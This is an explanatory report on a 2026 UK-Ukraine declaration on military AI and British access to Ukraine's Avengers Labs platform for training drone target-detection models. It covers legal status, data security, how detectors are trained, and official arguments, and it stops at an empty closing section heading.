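# The UK-Ukraine military AI partnership of August 2026 and British access to Avengers Labs

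## What the UK and Ukraine signed in Kyiv

On 24 August 2026 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy of Ukraine and Andy Burnham, the British Prime Minister, signed a joint declaration in Kyiv on developing military artificial intelligence together. Its title, slightly shortened, is the Joint Declaration of Intent on a UK-Ukraine Artificial Intelligence Partnership. On the same day the British government announced that the UK would become the first foreign partner with access to Avengers Labs, the Ukrainian defence ministry's platform for training AI models on labelled battlefield images. (British documents call the platform "Avengers AI Labs".)

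The day was the 35th anniversary of Ukraine's independence. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *European leaders mark Ukraine’s 35th Independence Day as Russian invasion pushes on* (2026), almost a dozen other European leaders were in Kyiv, and Burnham was on his first trip abroad since taking office in July. The office of the President of Ukraine (2026) reported on its news page that more than 30 countries, some of them online, took part in that day's meeting of the Coalition of the Willing, the group of states that support Ukraine against Russia. Britain also agreed that the missile maker MBDA could release classified information about the British parts of SCALP, a long-range cruise missile, to help set up assembly lines in Ukraine. AI was one item among several. The UK government's *PM meeting with President Zelenskyy of Ukraine* (2026), Downing Street's account of the leaders' talks,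 covers it in a single sentence near the end, which describes the partnership's potential to change public life in both countries and does not mention weapons.

The source for what Britain gained is a press release, the Prime Minister's Office's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* (2026). British researchers and companies are to train models on data from thousands of daylight cameras and infrared sensors across the battlefield. In return, the UK offers Ukraine the help of its universities, researchers and technology firms. The release went online at six in the evening, and the text of the declaration followed about ten minutes later. The declaration does not name Avengers Labs, so it contains no terms of access, such as who may use the platform, for how long or for what. The press release describes the UK only as "set to become" the first partner, which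 does not confirm that access has already been granted.

### The text of the declaration

The Prime Minister's Office's *Joint Declaration of Intent* (2026) is about a page long, with a preamble, five numbered parts and a closing sentence. In the preamble, the two leaders say that democracies must keep their technological edge to deter attack, and that they want to combine Ukraine's battlefield experience with Britain's technology, industry and research. They also commit to the "safe, responsible, and operationally decisive application of Defence AI". The declaration does not define "responsible" or address who decides what a weapon attacks.

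Part I, "Strategic Vision", aims to speed up the development and use of AI in both countries' armed forces, so as to strengthen Ukraine on the battlefield now and build what the leaders call next-generation forces later. This aim is purely military, while the press release also includes air traffic control and train systems among the possible uses. According to the press release, the work will start with defence and national security.

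In Part II the leaders divide the work among three "pillars".

- Government to government, the two states will develop models together, arrange "secure data and compute pathways", and carry out joint assurance. A pathway here is presumably a protected route by which data and computing power reach the people who build a model. Assurance is the work of testing a system and gathering evidence that it does what its makers intend.
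- Industry will develop, test and deploy AI tools for military problems that the two sides have agreed on. Companies are to do this through arrangements between the governments, which suggests that a British firm could not simply strike its own bargain with a Ukrainian unit and call it part of the partnership.
- Academia will do research on autonomy, AI assurance, cyber security and synthetic data, meaning artificial images or recordings that developers generate to fill gaps in the real ones.

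Part III, on principles, is the densest, and most of the later disputes go back to it. Cooperation is to respect "the sovereignty of each Party's assets and data". The natural reading is that Ukraine keeps the right to decide who uses Ukrainian data, and Britain the same for its own, but the leaders do not spell this out or address the harder case of a model that a British company has trained on Ukrainian images. Safeguards on data, intellectual property and export controls are to follow each country's existing legislation, so the declaration creates no common regime above it. Export controls are the licensing rules that let a government stop military goods, software and know-how from leaving the country. The results should also work with the equipment and procedures of NATO, the military alliance to which Britain belongs and Ukraine does not. The two countries may share the partnership's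 outputs with trusted allies only by mutual agreement, which on paper gives each of them a veto.

Part IV covers oversight in one sentence: the partnership will receive attention "at the highest political level", and senior defence officials will run it. The leaders do not name the officials, set up a committee or provide for reports to either parliament.

Part V sets out a "pilot-first" approach to starting the work, in which small trials come before any large programme and work already under way has priority. The press release mentions pilots with three British start-ups. "Further arrangements" are to follow "within the next few months", but the declaration gives no specific date and no sum of money. Stanciuc (2026), in *The UK and Ukraine have signed a declaration on AI-enabled military capabilities*, pointed out the missing funding the morning after the signing. She also wrote, incorrectly,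 that neither side had published the text. Downing Street had posted it the evening before.

The phrase about existing work follows a broader defence declaration that Zelenskyy and Burnham's predecessor, Keir Starmer, signed in London on 17 March 2026. In the *Ukraine-UK Enhanced Security and Defence Industrial Collaboration Declaration* (President of Ukraine, 2026), the two leaders recognised the value of data captured during the war, promised to speed up the exchange of defence data, and welcomed an agreement to build Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor drone, under licence in Britain. The March text does not mention artificial intelligence. The August text added that subject, covering models, computing power, assurance, and a place for universities. But the March declaration was firmer on follow-up. Its signatories said they would review how it was being carried out at least once a year,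 and the August text has no such clause.

The leaders state in the last sentence of the August declaration that the document reflects "shared political intent and does not create legally binding obligations".

### A declaration of intent and a treaty

A declaration of intent lets governments record an understanding without binding themselves under international law. It is similar to the better-known memorandum of understanding, which the Inner Temple Library's *FAQs researching treaties* describes as an informal record of a non-binding arrangement between states. If a state abandons a declaration of intent, the other side can protest and perhaps retaliate politically, but it doesn't have the legal claim that a breach of treaty would give it under international law. The US State Department's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* says that such a text "may carry significant moral or political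 weight", and a prime minister who signs one in Kyiv on Independence Day would face some political damage for dropping it.

Lawyers distinguish a treaty from a non-binding text by what the signatories intended, which they infer from the wording. Hill (2024), a treaty lawyer who advises the Foreign Office, sets out the British conventions in a set of slides, *‘Good’ or ‘bad’ practices on the types of provisions*. In a treaty, "parties" "agree" that they "shall" do things, and the treaty "enters into force". In a non-binding text, "participants" "decide" that they "will" do things, and the text "comes into effect". The August declaration mostly follows the second pattern and uses "will" throughout, but it refers to each "Party" and to "mutually agreed" objectives where Hill would have "participant" and "jointly decided". These exceptions matter little, because the closing disclaimer settles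 whether the declaration is binding.

A document's title does not reliably show whether it is binding. In their preamble, the leaders recall two earlier texts, one of which is the *UK-Ukraine Agreement on Security Co-operation* (2024). Although it is called an agreement, it refers to the two sides as "Participants" who "have decided" things, and it is not binding.

The One Hundred Year Partnership Agreement, which Starmer and Zelenskyy signed in Kyiv on 16 January 2025, is a treaty. The British government describes the AI deal as a key part of that partnership. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *One Hundred Year Partnership Agreement* (2025), the text presented to Parliament, has fourteen short articles on subjects from maritime security to migration. Under Article 1, the parties "shall deepen defence cooperation" and transfer technologies for joint production, with stronger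 protection for the intellectual property in what they transfer. Artificial intelligence appears only in the preamble, listed with quantum computing and biotechnology.

Ben Greenwood, who headed the Foreign Office's Ukraine department, told the House of Lords International Agreements Committee that making the treaty binding was "very much a Ukrainian core ask", because of the country's history with non-binding agreements (*Oral evidence*, 2025). He gave no example, but he probably meant the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States gave Ukraine assurances about its borders when Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its soil.

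The binding 100-year partnership treaty took nine months to go from signature to force. The British government laid it before both Houses in February 2025, and scrutiny ended on 1 May, according to the dates in UK Parliament's *One Hundred Year Partnership Agreement* (2025). European Pravda's *Zelenskyy signs off ratification of 100-year partnership agreement with UK* (2025) reported that the Ukrainian parliament voted to ratify it on 17 September. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine and UK 100-year partnership agreement comes into effect* (2025) reported that the parliament's speaker announced in mid-October that the treaty was in force. The AI declaration needed no vote in either country, and its signatories could publish it and start work on the same day. This is an advantage for software that both armies want quickly, but it also means that no parliamentary committee had to examine the text first.

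Ukraine gave up less than one might think by accepting the weaker form this time. Either state can leave the "hundred-year" treaty on six months' notice, and Article 14 requires the two governments to settle any dispute by talking to each other, without going to a court or tribunal. The Foreign Office maintained in its *Explanatory Memorandum on the One Hundred Year Partnership Agreement* (2025) that the treaty places "specific obligations" on the UK to cooperate. The House of Lords International Agreements Committee, in its *UK-Ukraine 100 Year Partnership Agreement* (2025), found the obligations "very general and aspirational" and concluded that the treaty's value lay mainly in the signal it sent. One of its witnesses, the war studies professor David Betz, called that value "nugatory". Others thought the signal worth having, and the Ukrainian campaigner Hanna Hopko called the treaty a historic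 milestone.

The two leaders made the concrete promises of January 2025 in a second, non-binding document, the President of Ukraine's *UK-Ukraine 100 Year Partnership Declaration*, which they signed alongside the treaty. It includes Britain's pledge of at least £3 billion a year in military aid. A year later, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's review, *One year of the UK–Ukraine One Hundred Year Partnership*, mentioned the pledge among its first points. Ukraine has therefore received non-binding promises from Britain before and considered them very important.

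The 2025 political declaration opens by invoking Article 11(3) of the treaty, which allows the parties to make further arrangements to carry it out. In the August 2026 AI declaration, the leaders only "recalled" the treaty, so the declaration belongs to the hundred-year partnership politically but does not formally rest on the treaty. This probably makes no practical difference, because an arrangement under Article 11(3) can be just as non-binding. More importantly, neither declaration gives Ukraine an enforceable right over its battlefield data or Britain a right to receive any. Such rights would have to come from the further arrangements, contracts with companies, or national law.

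### Drones, jamming and labelled images

Britain is interested in this data because small drones dominate the war in Ukraine. A drone with a camera costs a tiny fraction of the price of an aircraft or a guided missile, and a workshop can assemble one largely from commercial parts, so both armies fly them in huge numbers. Some are used to watch the front day and night. Others carry explosives, and pilots steer them by camera into vehicles, trenches or single soldiers. Air defences on both sides keep crewed aircraft away from the front, and drones have taken over much of the work that aircraft and artillery would otherwise do. Troops and vehicles moving in the open near the front must expect one drone to spot them and another to attack soon after. Russia also sends larger Shahed-type drones against targets far behind the front.

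Most small drones depend on radio to receive the pilot's commands and send back video. A jammer drowns out these signals by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. The defender has an advantage because a jammer near the target can be much closer to the drone than the pilot is, and in open air the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. If the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone and a jammer of equal power is 100 metres from it, the jammer's signal is 10,000 times stronger than the pilot's when it reaches the drone. A drone that dives towards the ground also tends to lose its line of sight to the pilot. The link is therefore most likely to fail in the last seconds, when the pilot most needs it.

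Pilots can get around jamming by changing frequencies, or by flying drones that unroll a thin fibre-optic cable behind them and need no radio. In July, ArmyInform's *Zelenskyy, UK PM Andy Burnham Hold First Meeting at Portsmouth Naval Base* (2026) reported that Britain supplies electronic-warfare equipment to protect Ukrainian drones, which Burnham said would help them strike more accurately. A small computer on the drone can also recognise the target in the camera picture and steer towards it after the radio link is lost. In this method, called terminal guidance, a person chooses the target and software flies the last stretch. Once someone has activated an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. Both terminal guidance and autonomous weapons need software that can recognise targets such as tanks in a picture.

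Object detection means finding the objects in an image and saying what kind each one is. A frame of video is a grid of numbers for the colour and brightness of each dot, and nothing in the grid marks where a tank is. So people make annotated frames by drawing a box round each object and giving it a name, such as tank, howitzer, infantry or Shahed, often with software that makes a first guess. A detection model takes in a frame without these marks and produces its own boxes, each with a name and a score for how likely the name is to be right.

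Before training, the model's millions of adjustable numbers have no connection with tanks, so the boxes it draws are meaningless. A training program compares these boxes with the human ones and computes a single figure for the error. It works out which small change to each adjustable number would reduce that error, makes those changes, and moves on to the next frames. After many rounds, the model's boxes closely match the annotators'. Nobody writes a rule for what a tank looks like. The model learns to recognise objects only from the examples, which is why a large stock of annotated frames is so valuable.

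Developers test the model on annotated frames that they kept out of training. A common rule counts a detection as correct if the model names the object correctly and the area shared by its box and the annotated box is at least half the total area they cover. Suppose both boxes are 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and one sits 20 pixels to the side of the other. They share 4,000 pixels and together cover 6,000, a ratio of 0.67, so the detection counts if the name is also right.

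A model can go wrong by missing a real tank or by marking a barn as one. If its users accept boxes with lower scores, they will miss fewer tanks but get more barns, so a single percentage never describes a detector fully. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the Ukrainian defence ministry's automated system analyses more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and, by the ministry's figure, identifies about 70% of enemy targets in real time. The report has no figure for false alarms. Object detection is useful even where there is no jamming, because no army has enough people to watch that much video attentively.

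Most of the material comes from DELTA, the battle-management system that Ukraine developed for its own forces. DELTA combines drone video and other reports into one shared picture, so commanders can see what other units have found. Ukraine built it for combat, but the video can also be used to train AI models once someone has marked the objects in it. By August 2026 the ministry had 5 million annotated images, mostly from DELTA, and it built Avengers Labs around them.

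## How Avengers Labs works

The Ukrainian defence ministry first used the name Avengers for software that finds Russian equipment in video. Avengers Labs came later and lets companies train their own models on the same annotated frames that the ministry used to train its software. Most of these frames come from combat video that units recorded for their own purposes.

### From the camera to the dataset

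The camera may be on a drone or a fixed mount overlooking part of the front. A daylight camera records reflected light. A thermal sensor, the usual infrared sensor on a drone, records the heat objects give off, so a person or a running engine stands out in the dark. Some of the footage is violent. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI*, an article on a Ukrainian government-backed news site, mentions videos of attacks in which a soldier jumps aside or a driver swerves to escape the drone.

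The video enters DELTA through its streaming module, VEZHA. Defense News reported in March 2026 that Yuriy Myronenko, a deputy defence minister, had stressed in an interview that the people fighting bring in the data themselves. So nobody has to arrange flights just to collect training images. The drawback is that the dataset shows what pilots had reason to film. It presumably contains plenty of footage of the roads and tree lines that Russian troops use, and much less of places where nothing was happening.

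DELTA also takes in satellite pictures, sensor readings, scouts' reports, data from allies and messages from informants in occupied territory, according to *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The drone video is the useful part for a model that has to recognise things through a drone's camera.

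The cameras record far more footage than anyone could label. Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* gives the scale in its title. The five million labelled frames would last only about 58 hours at 24 frames a second, a common rate for video, so they can only be a tiny sample of the footage.

A small sample is sensible because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical. Ten minutes of a parked tank would give 14,400 frames, and a model would learn much the same thing from each. A few frames each from many flights are more useful, and the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine has described its stock as coming from tens of thousands of combat flights. It is less clear how the ministry chooses frames. Its August 2026 announcement opening the platform, *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, states only that it keeps adding new data with "practical value in combat conditions".

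Annotators then label the objects. In the common file formats, each label consists of the object's class and four numbers for the position and size of the box around it. Identifying the object is the hard part. From a few hundred metres up, a howitzer under a net can look much like a truck under a net, and both may be pale smudges in a thermal image. If the annotator guesses wrong, training pushes the model towards the same mistake.

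The ministry's announcement does not cover who draws the boxes or who checks them. The ministry now has a working detector and may well use it to propose boxes for people to correct, which saves a lot of time. A known weakness of this method is that people tend to accept what the software proposes, so a vehicle that the software missed may stay without a box. The training program then treats that vehicle as background, and the next model learns to miss similar ones.

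### What the dataset contains

In August, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine listed the classes as tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry, and aerial targets such as Shahed drones and reconnaissance drones. The frames show them by day and by night. In September, the ministry put the total at more than 5 million frames. *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the platform also holds sensor data covering millions of object detections.

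The ministry's list contains only targets, but a detector also needs examples of things that are not targets, such as civilian cars, ambulances and Ukraine's own vehicles. These must appear in much of the footage, but the ministry has not said whether annotators label them separately or leave them as background. Separate labels matter because a model trained only on the label "tank" cannot identify a tank as Ukrainian.

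Avengers Labs has roughly 190 times as many frames as a free civilian dataset from the camera maker Teledyne FLIR, which covers daylight and thermal street scenes. The FLIR dataset has 26,442 annotated frames and about 520,000 boxes in 15 categories, including people, cars and traffic lights. The ministry argues that private companies could hardly build anything of similar size and quality to Avengers Labs, which is plausible because they cannot fly thousands of cameras over a battlefield.

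The number of frames is still a crude measure. More than a quarter of the Teledyne FLIR frames come from little more than five minutes of video, recorded at 24 frames a second. Those frames also average about 20 boxes each, while a view of an open field may contain a single vehicle. The ministry has not published the number of boxes or the share of each class for Avengers Labs. If most of the frames show tanks and trucks and only a few hundred show a rare air defence radar, a model trained on them will probably detect trucks well and the radar poorly, however large the total.

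### Training and testing a model

As a detection model learns to match the annotators' boxes, parts of it come to respond to particular patterns. Some respond to simple ones like edges and patches of brightness, and others combine these into larger shapes, such as a wheel, a barrel or a hull. Developers usually start with a model that has already learned edges and textures from ordinary photographs and continue training it on the new frames, which takes less data and time than training from scratch.

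The model learns any feature that tends to appear with a label, including coincidental ones. If nearly all the tanks in the training frames stand on snow, the model will rely partly on snow to identify a tank and will do worse in July. A tank that looks dark in daylight may look bright in a thermal image, so the model needs labelled examples of both. The main argument for a large and varied dataset is that the more the surroundings vary among examples with the same label, the less the model can rely on them.

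Companies can both train and test their models inside Avengers Labs. The testing may be as valuable as the training, since the main difficulty in military AI, according to the CSIS view that Defense News cited, is proving that an algorithm helps under real operating conditions. Developers have to keep test frames separate from training frames, which is easy to get wrong with video. If one frame of a flight is used for training and the next for testing, the two are nearly identical and the model's score will be too high. A fair test uses footage from different flights, preferably later ones.

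A finished model can run in DELTA, where it marks what it detects in incoming video for people to review, or on a drone, where it is used for terminal guidance. By September, Ukrainian units were using three products that companies had trained on the platform. Drones carrying such models also record video, some of which can be added to the dataset as new frames.

### Why the data must stay fresh

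A trained model needs retraining as the battlefield changes. Leaves fall, units repaint or cover their vehicles, and new types of drone appear. Russian crews have welded metal cages and whole sheds over their tanks to protect them from drones, and a tank inside a shed looks little like the tanks in older frames. The Center for Innovation and Development of Defence Technologies, the defence ministry's software developer, kept retraining its own detector for reasons like these. According to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Forces Use AI to Identify 12,000 Russian Targets Weekly*, the new data helped the detector recognise tanks hidden in forests and infantry fighting vehicles on dirt roads.

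How quickly a model goes out of date depends partly on how quickly Russian forces adapt. Several Ukrainian defence industry executives told CSIS that Russian forces once needed a month or more to adapt to a Ukrainian innovation and may now need only two or three days. The executives were describing countermeasures in general, some of which do not change how a vehicle looks. But even if the appearance of Russian equipment changes over months rather than days, a copy of the dataset made in August 2026 would steadily lose value. A partner therefore gains more from lasting access to the platform than from a single delivery of images, and Ukraine has something to offer for as long as it keeps adding to the dataset.

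### Why a model must fit on a drone

The computers that run DELTA can be as large as the ministry can afford, but a model for terminal guidance must run on the drone itself, where extra weight and power use shorten the flight. Cost matters even more. Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher, pointed out in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that an attack drone usually flies only once, so it makes little sense to fit it with an expensive chip. She said Ukraine instead runs smaller, simpler models on smaller, cheaper chips.

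Speed is the other constraint. According to Odessa Journal's *Ukrainian Defence Ministry showcases DELTA system and AI platform Avengers*, a report from a London conference, the earlier Avengers software took 2.2 seconds to identify a single target. That is quick for an analyst at a screen, but a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 60 metres in that time, so a model steering it has to process a frame in a small fraction of a second.

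Developers generally shrink a model by giving it fewer adjustable numbers and storing each one less precisely. This loses some accuracy, typically on objects that are small, distant or half hidden. Breaking Defense (2025) reported in March that AI guidance had been unworkable on small, cheap drones only 13 months earlier. Bondar estimates that the Ukrainian military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance, up from 0.5%. The government has since set a goal of putting computer vision on every drone at the front, and at that scale even a modest saving on each chip adds up.

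### The secure environment

Companies that use Avengers Labs have to bring their models to the data, whereas they would normally get a copy and train on their own computers. Participants cannot directly access or download the data, according to *Велика Британія першою серед партнерів долучається до Avengers Labs* (2026), an article in the Ukrainian computer magazine Компьютерное Обозрение that relayed the defence ministry's September announcement about Britain. They train and test their models inside a protected perimeter. RBC-Ukraine's *Britain to test drone AI on Ukraine’s Avengers Labs platform* reported that the ministry also ruled out transferring the data to another system.

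The ministry has given few technical details. In such secure environments, a developer usually connects remotely and submits a model with instructions for training it. The owner's computers train the model on the stored images and send back error figures and test scores. "No direct access" could mean that developers never see the images, or that they can view samples but not save them. The difference matters to engineers because the quickest way to find out why a model keeps missing vehicles is to look at the images it got wrong, which may reveal fog, an odd camera angle or a bad label.

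The trained model, however, has to leave the perimeter to run on a drone. Its weights are learned from the Ukrainian frames, although it contains no copies of them as such. Researchers have recovered training images from some kinds of AI model. This should be much harder with a detector, which outputs boxes and labels, but the risk is a reason not to rely on the download ban alone.

The ministry also anonymises the data and releases it only after a delay, so as not to endanger soldiers who are still fighting, Livingstone reported. Raw drone video often has coordinates, height and time printed across the picture, and the record of a stream may identify the unit that sent it. If Russian officers knew which roads Ukrainian drones had been watching that morning, they could choose other roads or work out where the pilots were. The same footage would be much less useful to them a month later.

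In its September announcement, the ministry did not specify what it removes or how long it waits. Deleting coordinates would not hide the location in every frame, because someone with satellite pictures can find a place from a bend in a river or a row of ruined houses. Analysts regularly do this with videos both armies publish. The delay protects soldiers even when someone identifies the location, so it is probably the stronger measure.

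A deliberate delay also works against the need for fresh data. In March, Defense News described the datasets as updated "in almost real time", which is hard to reconcile with such a delay unless new frames arrive constantly but are already some days or weeks old. A delay of a few days would matter little to developers. After several months, the training material would lack the newest Russian vehicles and camouflage, so companies would be preparing their models for an earlier stage of the war.

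The platform is also separate from the rest of DELTA. In its March 2026 announcement, *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield*, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine promised training "without direct access to sensitive databases". A company that trains a tank detector should therefore be unable to access the live picture of where Ukrainian units are. This is probably the most important barrier for Ukraine, because an intruder in the live system could get people killed within hours, while the loss of old images would be less serious.

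The only public evidence on the platform's security standards is a remark by Myronenko, reported by Defense News. He said that its security follows standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and that "Big Four" firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, the accounting and consulting groups) audit it every year. NIST publishes widely used catalogues of security measures, from access rights to the logging of user activity. Defense News did not name the particular standard or the firm.

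Myronenko made the remark in February 2026, before any company had access. The ministry had set up Avengers Labs only that year, too recently for a series of yearly audits, so he may have been describing DELTA. Even an audit of Avengers Labs itself would show only that certain safeguards existed and worked when the auditors checked them. An outsider cannot judge from his remark how well Avengers Labs would withstand a determined Russian attempt to break in.

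### From volunteer software to a training platform

Ukraine can offer such a dataset because its army's video flows into one system, DELTA. A group called Aerorozvidka started DELTA as a volunteer project in 2016, according to CSIS. The military was developing an official rival, Dzvin, but bureaucracy and corruption held it back, and by the time of the CSIS study officers regarded DELTA as the standard. The defence ministry formally adopted DELTA in 2023 and handed it to the Center for Innovation and Development of Defence Technologies, which the ministry had founded in 2021 to improve how it ran software projects. In 2024 the developers began adding AI to DELTA, at first to identify enemy forces in video and text.

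The earlier Avengers software came out of this work. It analysed video from drones and fixed cameras within VEZHA to help operators, who get tired and miss things after hours of watching. The ministry reported that it detected 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. That would be more than 600,000 a year, far more vehicles than Russia has at the front, so the figure must include many repeated sightings of the same ones. UNITED24 Media reported that Kateryna Chernohorenko, then a deputy defence minister, described plans to expand the software's cloud capacity and develop AI for drones. At that stage the ministry was still training a model for its own use.

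In early 2026, the Center set up a platform on which others could train models. In March, the Cabinet of Ministers adopted Resolution No. 310, which made it possible for companies and foreign partners to gain access. Mykhailo Fedorov, the defence minister, called the arrangement "win-win" because partners would get real data and Ukraine would get autonomous systems for the front sooner. On 10 August, the ministry announced that Ukrainian defence companies had access and that the first of them had signed licences. Zelenskyy and Burnham signed their declaration two weeks later.

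More than 30 Ukrainian companies were training models on the platform by late September, when the ministry named Britain as the first foreign partner whose companies would join. Denmark followed in November with a letter of intent that covers access to Avengers Labs (Singsit, 2026, *Ukraine, Denmark agree on defence AI cooperation, Avengers Labs access*).

### Brave1 Dataroom

The defence ministry's own Center created Avengers Labs, which is separate from Brave1 Dataroom, another secure environment where companies train military AI on Ukrainian data. The Dataroom opened first, in January 2026 (Gosselin-Malo, 2026, *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*). It belongs to Brave1, the government's support programme for defence start-ups. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, supplied the Dataroom's software and helped create it alongside two ministries, the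 armed forces and a military intelligence research institute.

The Dataroom and Avengers Labs also began with different data. The Dataroom's first job was to help interceptor drones find and destroy other drones, so it started with daylight and thermal images of objects in the air, especially Shaheds, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*. The recordings cover different kinds of weather, times of day and sensors. Avengers Labs also includes aerial targets, but much of its list is ground targets. These are different problems for a developer, because a Shahed is often a small, fast object against an empty sky, while a tank may be large and motionless but half covered by trees.

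The Dataroom has had more users, with more than 100 Ukrainian companies having access by June 2026, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. When the Dataroom launched, the ministry offered it to Ukrainian developers who passed a security check, whereas it planned from the start to admit foreign partners to Avengers Labs. The access that Downing Street announced in August did not include the Dataroom.

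This division may not last, because the ministry announced in late November that it would combine the two platforms, beginning with models that detect and intercept drones such as the Shahed. By then more than 130 companies in the Dataroom had developed over 1,000 models for intercepting aerial targets, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Платформи Brave1 Dataroom та Avengers Labs об'єднають для створення AI-моделей* (2026). The ministry expects developers to get more data and better tools for checking their models, and wants to bring in more foreign partners under present and future agreements between governments. British companies could then gain access to the Dataroom's material too, although the ministry has not promised this.

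## What supporters and critics say

British and Ukrainian ministers have made most of the public case for giving Britain access to Avengers Labs. The Ukrainians made much of their case in March 2026, five months before the signing, when they opened the platform to partners in general. Many of the objections are older and are about AI in war generally, rather than any particular agreement.

### The British government's case

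British forces cannot collect images like these themselves, because Britain is not fighting a war of this kind. They can film their own tanks on a training ground, but those crews are not hiding from a real enemy. Engineers call the difference between a simulation and real operating conditions the "sim-to-real" gap. Macaulay (2026), in *How Ukraine is transforming its battlefield data into a world-first AI training*, wrote that this gap can make sophisticated Western drones fail when they meet jamming and unfamiliar conditions. A company that trains and tests on Ukrainian footage has a chance to find such failures before soldiers encounter them. The Prime Minister's Office called the platform a "goldmine of battlefield data" and promised that British researchers would be able to "plug and play".

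Wes Streeting, the Defence Secretary, gave deterrence as another reason for the partnership in September, when his ministry invited companies to apply for access. In a statement that Livingstone quoted, he said British firms would keep advancing defence technology, "deterring our enemies and making us safer at home", and Ukraine would grow stronger too. Deterrence depends on what an opponent expects. If Russian planners believe that British drones can find tanks in a wood even when the drones' radio links are jammed, they will expect heavier losses from an attack on a NATO country.

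Burnham and Zelenskyy also linked the two countries' security, saying in the declaration published by the UK government that Ukraine's defence contributes to the stability of NATO's eastern flank. On that view, an AI model that helps a Ukrainian unit this winter also protects Britain, even if no British soldier ever uses it.

Another argument is soldiers' safety. The British defence ministry's Rapid AI Delivery Task Force (RAID) is choosing the companies. According to Компьютерное Обозрение, it aims to give the armed forces technology that improves their decisions and makes dangerous work less risky, and to keep ahead of opponents who are developing military AI quickly.

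Burnham made an economic case for the partnership, promising "growth in every postcode here at home". One pilot project uses Ukrainian data to turn buried fibre-optic cable into a sensor that guards military bases against what the government called "protestors and hostile actors". The government hopes the technology could later protect airports, prisons, railways and energy plants, which would give its makers many more customers. In another pilot, the two countries will explore low-power AI chips for drones and robots.

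Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, called the partnership "AI sovereignty in practice", meaning that Britain would build its own capabilities using what Ukraine has learned at the front. The phrase reflects a worry that a country which buys military AI abroad may depend on the seller for repairs, updates and sometimes permission to use it. In September Narayan again described the work as helping an ally while strengthening "sovereign capability here in Britain".

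None of these statements describes what British forces would do with a finished model. *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that, three days after the signing, a British defence source confirmed that Britain was considering the data "for decision support and target identification functions". Decision support software sorts information and may suggest options to a commander. Target identification means establishing what an object is before anyone attacks it.

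### The Ukrainian government's case

Mykhailo Fedorov, who was defence minister when Ukraine opened the platform, cited competition with Russia as the reason. In the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's March announcement, he said Ukraine had to win "every technological cycle" and that AI was one of the main areas of that competition. He wanted drones and other systems that could find targets faster, analyse the situation and help people decide. Fedorov had left the post after about six months, before Burnham came to Kyiv. His statements explain why Ukraine wanted foreign partners on the platform, but he was not commenting on the agreement with Britain.

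Part of the argument for more autonomy is the size of the war, because people cannot review everything that such a large force does and sees. *Inside Ukraine's plans to become a global military data hub* (Macaulay, 2026) reported that Ukraine had around 900,000 troops on active duty and planned to make 7 million military drones in 2026. Macaulay interviewed Yuriy Myronenko in his last days as a deputy defence minister. Myronenko, who had commanded a drone unit in Zaporizhzhia before joining the government, said there are always communications problems in battlefield conditions. He expected the dataset to appeal especially to drone developers because it helps them build drones that keep working through those problems.

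Ukraine is also short of soldiers. In one of his first speeches as minister, Fedorov said that 200,000 were absent without leave. This helps explain why the two countries want to begin with models for drone swarms, in which drones coordinate with one another so that one person can direct many. The Ukrainian ministry expects swarms to help supply troops as well as carry out precise attacks.

The Kyiv Independent's *UK gains access to Ukraine's AI battlefield data in landmark new defense* (2026) reported that in April Ukraine's Ministry of Defence counted more than 200 companies developing or making AI-powered drones. But in June the ministry said it was expanding its work with foreign companies to reach its goal of AI on every frontline drone. More teams mean more attempts at each problem. If a British company's model fails, Ukraine has lost little, provided the data stayed safe, and if it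 succeeds, a Ukrainian unit may get it years before a domestic team would have built it.

Prime Minister Yulia Svyrydenko made a similar argument when her cabinet approved what she called an experimental project. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *Cabinet launches project providing access to battlefield data for training AI drone* (2026), she wrote that the project would help the army "more effectively detect and strike the enemy". She also said that companies badly want the data because it exists nowhere else.

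That demand gives Ukraine something to trade. A year before the signing, Fedorov, then deputy prime minister and head of the digital ministry, called the data "priceless for any country". In Reuters' *Ukraine sees 'priceless' digital battlefield data trove as key to West's support* (2025), he described it as one of Kyiv's "cards" in negotiations over support and said Ukraine was being "very careful" about sharing it. Ukraine has to ask its allies for missiles, money and ammunition, which would usually make it the weaker side in a negotiation, but its allies want this data and can't get it elsewhere.

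Officials have been less clear about what Ukraine would get in return. When Macaulay pressed him on this in March, Myronenko played down money and avoided the question of a commercial fee. He preferred companies from close partner countries that could help solve particular military problems. He suggested that a partner might provide its own data or help "maybe with resources, maybe with ammunition". The academic and technical help that Britain offered in August is closer to the problem-solving he described than to a supply of ammunition.

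Fedorov had also appealed to the allies' own safety. "At the same time, you're reinforcing Europe," he said of support for Ukraine in Resilience Media's *An Exclusive Interview with Mykhailo Fedorov on Ukraine’s AI War Room* (2025). He made the same argument about sharing data in April 2026, when Ukraine announced a similar partnership with Germany. He said partners would use the data to develop technology and "strengthen their own capabilities" (quoted in Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). Ukraine gains too, because better-armed neighbours can help it more as allies.

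### Reactions in the press and in parliament

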